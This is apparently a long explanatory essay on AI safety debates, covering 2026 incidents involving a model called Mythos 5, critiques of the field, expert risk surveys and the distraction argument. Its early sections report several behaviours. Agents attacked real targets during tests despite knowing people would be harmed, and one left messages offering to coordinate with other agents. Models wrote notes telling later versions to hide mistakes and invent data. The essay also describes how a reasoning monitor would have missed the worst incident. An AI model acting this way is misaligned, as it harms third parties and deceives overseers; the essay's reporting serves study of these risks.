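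*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's own experiments. In simulated reruns, the model often attacked even after stating, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Repeatedly telling it that the target was a real person outside the test did not reduce the attacks. Other companies' models showed similar but less marked results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

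It is harder to say how far these incidents generalise. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. In its four cases, it saw no attempt at concealment and no aims beyond the assigned task, and it does not regard them as a new kind of failure. AISI saw more worrying behaviour, including one agent that left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, but its staff stress that they observed a small number of events under unusual conditions.

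These incidents greatly weaken the objection that loss of control is science fiction, which Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) was still making in July. But they provide no evidence that a machine wants power. An agent that deceives a stranger to finish an exercise resembles Nick Bostrom's machine pursuing a badly described goal much more than Elon Musk's demon.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two of AI safety's best-known sceptics, now agree that part of the field needs more resources. Their September 2026 essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, describes a partial shift in their views. They think known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they no longer expect existing methods to take care of control. They want investment in better ways of controlling capable agents, in usable tools, and in organisations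 that will adopt them, and they remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. Compared with many safety researchers, they put less weight on alignment, which AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, and they focus on containing a model whether or not it does.

The incidents are not evidence about how fast AI will change the economy, who funds safety research, or whether the rules AI companies favour would benefit those companies.

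### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The claim about irreversible errors has the least evidence behind it. People caught and contained the British incident, and GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind, which gives sceptics some reassurance. AISI was less reassured, because in several cases the margin was narrow and depended more on an alert person than on any technical barrier.

The charge of speculation still has force against claims that future AI systems could do permanent harm, because those systems don't exist yet. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* (The Indian Express, 2026) replies that there is no empirical method for calculating such a number. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to such estimates in July 2024, in an essay subtitled "How speculation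 gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026), written by people who have spent their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe, says it would be more useful to describe the actual steps by which the disaster would happen than to give a percentage. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to look a lot like old ones.

Some critics go further and call the fear unfalsifiable, because a model's misbehaviour is taken as confirming the danger and its good behaviour as possible concealment. The best answer is to write down the warning signs in advance. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) did so in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published in February, several months before the disclosures. In August the institute compared the incidents with its list, which includes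 deception, manipulation and taking resources without permission. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the incidents at Level 2 on a five-level scale that starts at Level 0 (normal).

That is better than prediction after the fact, but the same institute wrote the scale and applied it, and "deception" is a loose enough category that somebody was likely to find it. A Level 2 rating also doesn't measure the odds of extinction. The evidence now supports fairly specific claims about how current models misbehave, but those claims can't be used to support Hubinger's 10% estimate.

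Funding safety research does not require a reliable probability estimate, though. The Indian Express columnist rejects the forecasts and still thinks precaution is justified. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy, which seems hard to do without research. A reliable probability matters much more for a measure such as a ban, which has serious drawbacks of its own. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI system that could help somebody design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine against it, and a ban would prevent both. Funding safety research would delay the vaccine only to the extent that it drew away people who would have worked on it.

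### Whether early work helps

Even if dangerous AI systems are coming, research on today's models might teach nothing about them, or might turn out to be ordinary product improvement labelled as safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) offers quantitative evidence for the second concern. The study compared scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to evaluate their models, with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely in line with both general ability and the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* recommends limiting safety research to goals that researchers can measurably separate from increases in general ability.

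Mythos 5 is an exception to the pattern of 2024. The Indian Express reported in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) that AISI's researchers saw motivated reasoning in it more often than in Anthropic's less capable models. Greater ability did not bring better conduct in this case, so safety research had a problem to fix that scaling had not.

Anthropic may also have found part of a remedy. When its researchers added more training aimed at alignment, biased reasoning fell on a test kept out of the training. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is still a high rate. This is roughly the kind of separate, measurable goal that *Safetywashing* recommended. But Anthropic was testing its own products, it could not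 identify a single cause, and the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated.

Other results show that the methods are immature. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of the problem. One of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning contained a persuasive argument that nothing was real. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that researchers can't yet show whether this sort of behaviour is inevitable. That uncertainty is a good reason to begin the research before the next generation of models.

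It also means that Ng was partly right in 2015. Most of what researchers know about biased reasoning in agents comes from agents that did not exist then. Anthropic's investigation did draw on earlier research into the inner workings of neural networks, but the company said this evidence only "weakly" suggested a gap between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. The argument for early work is strongest for research slightly ahead of current systems, and weaker for research that tries to settle everything before future systems arrive.

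### A small field with its own habits

More people work on the risks of AI now than in 2014, when Stephen Hawking complained that hardly anyone did. Large AI companies employ alignment teams, and the British government has its own institute. Hobbhahn said that the laboratories have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models from misbehaving. He meant that the problem must be hard, since they have still failed, but a funding agency might instead conclude that companies with so much to gain from a solution should pay for it.

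Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to justify going at maximum speed, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (2026). In one of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed, models in training wrote notes telling later versions of themselves to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

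Companies have least reason to fund work that might embarrass them. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. That is generous for a company, but it is voluntary, as are the agreements that give AISI access to advanced models. The claim that safety research is neglected is therefore strongest for independent testing, which is a better candidate for public money than alignment research in general.

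Another criticism is that the field is insular. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how a community grew up around effective altruism and existential risk. Its members spread their ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and a newcomer can go through most of these without meeting an outsider who disagrees. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* grants that researchers escaped some of academia's baggage this way, but suggests that they may also have lost some of its strengths. Philanthropists sympathetic to effective altruism also fund much of the work, which gives a few people a lot of influence over which questions seem important.

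Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much harsher version of this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the race to build human-level AI to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and say that the race's backers use the language of "safety" to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised people. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety rules, instead of one system meant to do everything.

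An idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. The worry also predates its present funders, as *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical account from Tech Policy Press, shows. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. Gebru and Torres's practical advice is also close to what many safety advocates want, since anyone who thinks general-purpose systems are uncontrollable should also prefer narrow ones. Both groups could support a demand to stop building general-purpose systems, though they would disagree about nearly all the reasons for it.

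The charge of insularity is still a good reason to be careful about where the money goes. Some safety researchers share the concern, or at least are willing to discuss it. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field what big mistakes their community had made, and urged them to give their own opinions rather than defer to others. A funder who took the criticism seriously would pay for university groups, hostile reviewers and attempts to repeat published results, since cutting the budget would leave only insiders doing the work.

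### Who gains from the warnings

Regulatory capture is the objection that experiments on models cannot answer, because it concerns the motives and interests of the people giving the warnings. Capture does not require a conspiracy. As the ITWeb columnist argues, companies can shape regulation without writing the rules if they influence which risks get attention, whose expertise counts and which remedies look feasible. An agenda focused on a hypothetical superintelligence might then leave the companies' current conduct unaddressed.

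Like Baum, the columnist compares this with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, but the comparison is awkward because several AI companies advertise the danger of their products. Critics therefore need to attribute a different motive to the companies. One is that licensing or expensive tests would burden small competitors more than large ones. Another is that company leaders want an excuse to slow spending on a race that nobody can win. The Breakthrough Journal writers mention this second motive among the "corporate conspiracies" that distract from the risks.

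Anthropic's conduct can support either reading. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and it used its September report on the incidents to argue for coordinated "pacing" of AI development, which might help a firm already near the front. But it also admitted in the report that its checks had failed and that its first explanation was wrong, which would be odd in a piece of marketing. *When AI goes rogue* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that over 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support slower development. Staff also have a financial interest in their employers, so the letter is weaker evidence of independence than the number of signatures suggests. The strongest findings against the capture theory come from AISI, which has no products to sell, although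 the British government does want AI investment.

Industry capture is a stronger objection to AI rules than to AI safety research. One way to judge a proposed rule is by who would pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and Martin also favours clearer civil liability. That would cost the leading developers money whenever their systems did damage, whereas a licence that only a few firms could afford would cost them much less and might even protect them from competition. A government that suspects companies of exaggerating needs people who can check their claims without depending on them for funding. That suspicion therefore strengthens the case for independent safety research and weakens the case for letting laboratories decide what it should study.

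### A position in the middle

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think much of the dispute over AI safety comes from treating it as a project about extinction. They argue that this makes researchers who care about safe systems but not about that risk feel excluded, gives the public a false idea of what the field does, and leads people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They would place AI safety within the long tradition of making technology safe, and they expect broader participation to bring in more funding. They would keep existential risk in the field, describing it as a significant area of research and policy debate. Surveys of expert opinion can't settle whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from other harms.

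The Mythos 5 incident fits their approach. For the maintainer who received the malicious code, it was an ordinary security and reliability problem, while someone worried about superintelligence would see it as an early sign of how a goal-directed system behaves when its instructions leave a gap. Better monitoring, properly isolated tests and independent investigation would help both, and neither has to persuade the other first. Kapoor and Narayanan, on the sceptical side, propose similar measures.

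But a broad definition also has problems. If AI safety covers everything from mislabelled data to extinction, a government can announce a large safety budget and spend all of it on better image recognition. A broad definition may not reduce resistance either. Conservatives in the United States came to distrust the phrase partly because it had come to include bias and offensive speech, so broadening it might win over ethics researchers but lose Republican senators.

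Defining AI safety broadly also avoids the question of how much priority it deserves. The events of 2026 make a good case for spending more on controlling and independently testing AI agents, even for someone who doubts every forecast of extinction. Ranking AI safety above pandemics or climate change requires a stronger case, because the ranking depends on the chance of an irreversible mistake, and there is still no measurement of that chance.

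## What do AI experts think, and why do they disagree?

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause an irreversible disaster, so researchers have asked specialists to guess. Most who answer want more safety research, and a typical respondent puts the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. That figure made headlines in January 2024, but it depends a good deal on how researchers word the question and whom they ask.

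### The longest series

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, she still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the 2023 survey is the latest with published results. For that survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 15%) responded. To attract researchers with no strong views on risk, the team paid about $50 and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

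Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
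| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Respondents who want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though the 2023 respondents expected very capable machines 13 years sooner. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

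Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much society should prioritise safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The answers appear to show clear support for giving it more priority, but it was easy to say yes because nobody had to say what should get less. The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Half the 2023 respondents also saw an example about biased AI, which made no difference to the answers, so the dispute between safety and ethics advocates over what counts as safety research doesn't seem to matter much to ordinary researchers.

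In a 2023 survey, respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Although 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. If a research priority must rank above other problems, these researchers as a group did not consider this one. They answered almost three years before the security-test incidents of 2026 and might answer differently now.

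### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version was about the chance that AI progress would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another specified that the cause would be "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year limit to the general wording.

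Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. But respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, against 5% for the other versions of the question. The answers differed less than the medians. Of those asked about loss of control, 51% said 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference around the halfway point was enough to double the median.

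Other effects of wording are larger. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing all *tasks* better than people, the 50% date was 2047, but when they asked about all *occupations*, it was 2116. For tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away when people were asked to name the year, and 34 years away when they were asked for the probability by given years.

The most awkward case comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues. They gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who weren't asked this way. Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that as far as she knows researchers have seen the effect only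 once. Her reply answers the rounding objection well, but it doesn't settle whether most people have a stable estimate in mind.

Survey respondents may also have different disasters in mind. Headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity", which prompted Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace accepts part of the criticism. Her wording includes disempowerment as well as extinction, some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%.

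"Catastrophe" is an even looser term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, funded by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, and for 18 of them they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. A very bad cyberattack might meet the financial threshold without threatening humanity.

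The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the odds of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and of a much smaller event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

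| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit, or 100 years | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 (Karger's tournament) | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Karger's tournament) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
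| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people killed, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people killed, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

A campaigner could honestly tell a senator that experts see a 62% chance of an AI disaster, and a lobbyist could reply just as honestly that good forecasters put the chance of extinction below 0.5%. These estimates don't conflict, because they are about different events. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards.

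Saeri and colleagues' ranking of risks is probably more useful than their percentages. The five risks ranked most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The experts did not divide into separate camps worried about future and present risks.

### Who answers

Most AI researchers don't reply to these surveys. A 15% response rate is respectable for the field, since O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in a larger survey of AI researchers published in 2025. But if worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how worried researchers are.

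In the online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the safety researcher Paul Christiano worked through a bad case of response bias. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the roughly 40% of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, would represent only about 20% of the field. For example, if 180 of 1,000 researchers were worried, and 30% of them replied compared with 10% of the others, the sample would contain 54 worried researchers and 82 others. Worried researchers would then make up 40% of the sample, though they were only 18% of the field.

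Grace has a good reason to doubt that this happened on such a scale. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to have taken the survey because of it, also had a median of 5%. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers at the extinction questions. This makes a large distortion of the median unlikely, though it is weaker evidence about the share of researchers who gave 10% or more. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, as Grace acknowledges, and it would help if other teams repeated the survey.

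Survey results can also depend on which experts are asked. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts. Pew emailed 7,933 people in the United States who had spoken or published at any of 21 conferences, and about 13% took part. The conferences included technical meetings, business summits and conferences on fairness and ethics. Pew also asked 5,410 American adults many of the same questions.

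The experts were far more optimistic than the public. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 25% were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. But the two groups were equally worried about biased decisions (55% each). They also had similar views on regulation: 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public feared that the government would regulate too little rather than too much, so some experts evidently expect AI to do good and still want more rules for it.

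Experts' views also differed by gender and workplace. Sixty-three percent of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A survey that reached mostly industry staff would therefore find much more trust in companies than one that reached mostly academics, even if nobody had changed their mind.

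Some surveys also have a sponsor with an interest in the result. Most of the national security professionals surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. The trade-off between safety and leadership is close to the one the campaign wants people to consider, though that doesn't make the answers false.

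### Do sceptics just know less about the subject?

One explanation for the disagreement is that sceptics have not read the safety literature. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would try to preserve itself.

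Only 21% of the AI experts in Field's survey knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that a capable system will seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal. Experts who knew less about such concepts tended to worry less. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement.

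People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field's own experiment is evidence against ignorance being the main cause of the disagreement. Participants' views barely changed after they read a short passage, in some cases a warning from Russell or from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

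The sample is small and came partly from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the work. Still, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is coherent because a problem can be real even if some people exaggerate it.

Expectations about how fast AI will advance probably explain more of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a mass-casualty AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. This suggests that two experts could agree on how dangerous a given system would be and still give risk estimates that differ fivefold, because they disagree about when it will arrive.

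In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the panel's first results. They attributed roughly half the variation in its forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of the AI laboratories' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

### Taking the arguments apart

Surveys rarely record the reasoning behind people's conclusions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to recover that reasoning from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show on which many leading AI researchers and executives have appeared. Two AI models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently broke each guest's remarks about AI's risks and effects into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and produced a final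 version. It contained 1,943 conclusions, most resting on four to seven premises.

They sorted premises into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. In 76% of the arguments, the models also filled in steps that the speaker had left unsaid.

On existential risk, the podcast yielded 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after removing those in which both came from the same person. The models classified 82.0% of these pairs as contradictory, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions at once. The figure was only 36.9% for conclusions about jobs and 25.7% for those about human relationships. AI could create new kinds of work while the gains go mainly to the rich, but it is much harder for optimists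 and pessimists to both be right about whether people will keep control of a superintelligence.

Koçak and colleagues then looked for the root of each contradiction, meaning a disagreement that does not simply follow from another one.

| Type of premise | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
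| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The first two columns of figures differ because speakers talk mostly about present facts but disagree mostly about causes and predictions. Values account for a smaller share of the disagreements than of the discussion. The exception is the debate about AI companions, where guests also disagree about what counts as a real relationship.

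### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development will keep them manageable. Part of his reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Any AI that tries to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart (a forecast).
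- The assistant will block the manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail (a cause).
- New technologies have always provoked countermeasures (a fact).
- Breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead (a cause).

Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. He forecast that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and that some people will want to misuse them. He argued that guaranteeing their safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. His argument also relies on an unstated premise, that nobody has ever managed this with complex software. He added that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but would get no second chance after an existential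 catastrophe.

The two men agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they hold similar views of what AI can do now. Koçak and colleagues trace the quarrel to three roots:

- Will capability grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? This is a forecast, and four lesser disagreements follow from it.
- Could many well-behaved AI systems contain a bad one, so that people recover from the failure? This is about causes.
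- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about disasters that allow no recovery? The models classed this as a question of fact.

The last label is debatable. Whether the past is a guide to an unprecedented event is a judgement about evidence, which historical records can't settle. LeCun and Yampolskiy also seem to disagree about standards, which the breakdown misses. LeCun asks whether the risks are manageable, as they are with aircraft, while Yampolskiy wants a guarantee that holds for ever. How safe AI needs to be is at least partly a question of values, even if neither man put it that way.

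More generally, the method captures the reasons people give on a podcast, which may not be the reasons they hold their views, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. One host chose the guests, and AI models supplied many of the unspoken premises. Two human reviewers checked samples of the extracted arguments, which is some reassurance, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

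### Months of talking, and little agreement

An adversarial collaboration organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, a very different exercise, supports this pattern. Small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together over several months to find out why they disagreed. According to Koçak and colleagues, the participants traced their disagreement to differences in causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, and moral conflict played little part, even though unstated values had plenty of time to surface. The two sides still hardly converged.

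Experts who share values and disagree only about how the world works still cannot settle the matter, because most of the evidence that would settle it lies in the future. Discussion cannot show whether AI will improve gradually through the 2030s, and each side can explain the present in its own terms. New evidence changes minds more than discussion does, as it did for Narayanan and Kapoor after the incidents of 2026, though it moved them only part of the way. Koçak and colleagues expect their map of the dispute to help onlookers more than the people in it.

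LeCun's and Yampolskiy's premises are not partisan. A Republican or a Democrat could believe that AI capability will arrive gradually, or that software is never free of bugs, without giving up any other belief. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have similar fears about AI but support very different policies. Politicians can still use either side of the scientific dispute for partisan ends, and the experts themselves may well have party loyalties.

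Values play a larger part in people's views on what the state should do about AI than in their views on what AI will do. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a course in AI. Individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and distrust of technology all helped explain people's attitudes. People who expected AI to bring benefits were more willing to see it used, but that expectation did not drive their views on governing it. The students, a rough stand-in for experts, were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it.

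In this research, individualists want government to do less when collective welfare conflicts with personal choice, an issue American parties already argue about. Two people could accept the same 5% estimate and draw opposite conclusions about a licensing law. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts and causes may turn into conflicts of identity, which new evidence would do much less to resolve.

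## Do warnings of extinction change minds or crowd out other harms?

Most people encounter the idea that AI could cause human extinction in headlines. Some ethics researchers think these headlines do harm because public attention is limited, and people who fear a hypothetical superintelligence may ignore biased software or surveillance. This distraction argument is partly a judgement about what matters most, but researchers can test its claim that warnings of extinction draw attention away from other harms.

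The worry that warnings of extinction crowd out other harms predates ChatGPT. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar admired the "wonderful stories" in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books, but added that a danger that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one. The argument spread in the spring of 2023, after the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and wrote that dwelling on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI already affects.

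The best-known version of the argument that warnings of extinction crowd out other harms is *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations race to develop AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them, and that the image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes.

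*Nature and the machines* replied that Nature, as an influential journal, should have considered the consequences of being wrong. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people could worry about extinction and still talk about present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

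### Testing the argument on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in all. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about extinction and similar catastrophes, one about present harms and one about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

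Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read extinction headlines and the control group.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
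| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The extinction headlines raised worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one figure in the table, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In Study 1 the extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's title is firmer than these mixed results, and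 their text reports only no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and they rated the two about equally serious if they happened. Hoes has no obvious bias towards safety advocates, and she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complained about that phrase but welcomed the finding.

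The participants were online volunteers, balanced by ideology and gender but not fully representative of either country. They saw the headlines once and answered immediately. The more serious limit is that participants did not have to choose between risks. They could rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, whereas editors have limited front-page space and foundations have limited money for grants.

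### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

Nature's editors blamed doomsday talk for an arms race and for the prominence of executives, and Hoes and Gilardi tested neither claim. What individual readers worry about was not the editors' main complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is roughly right that the experiments count against distraction within one person's mind but leave open how institutions set agendas, award funding and choose which experts to consult. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the overview cites, argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

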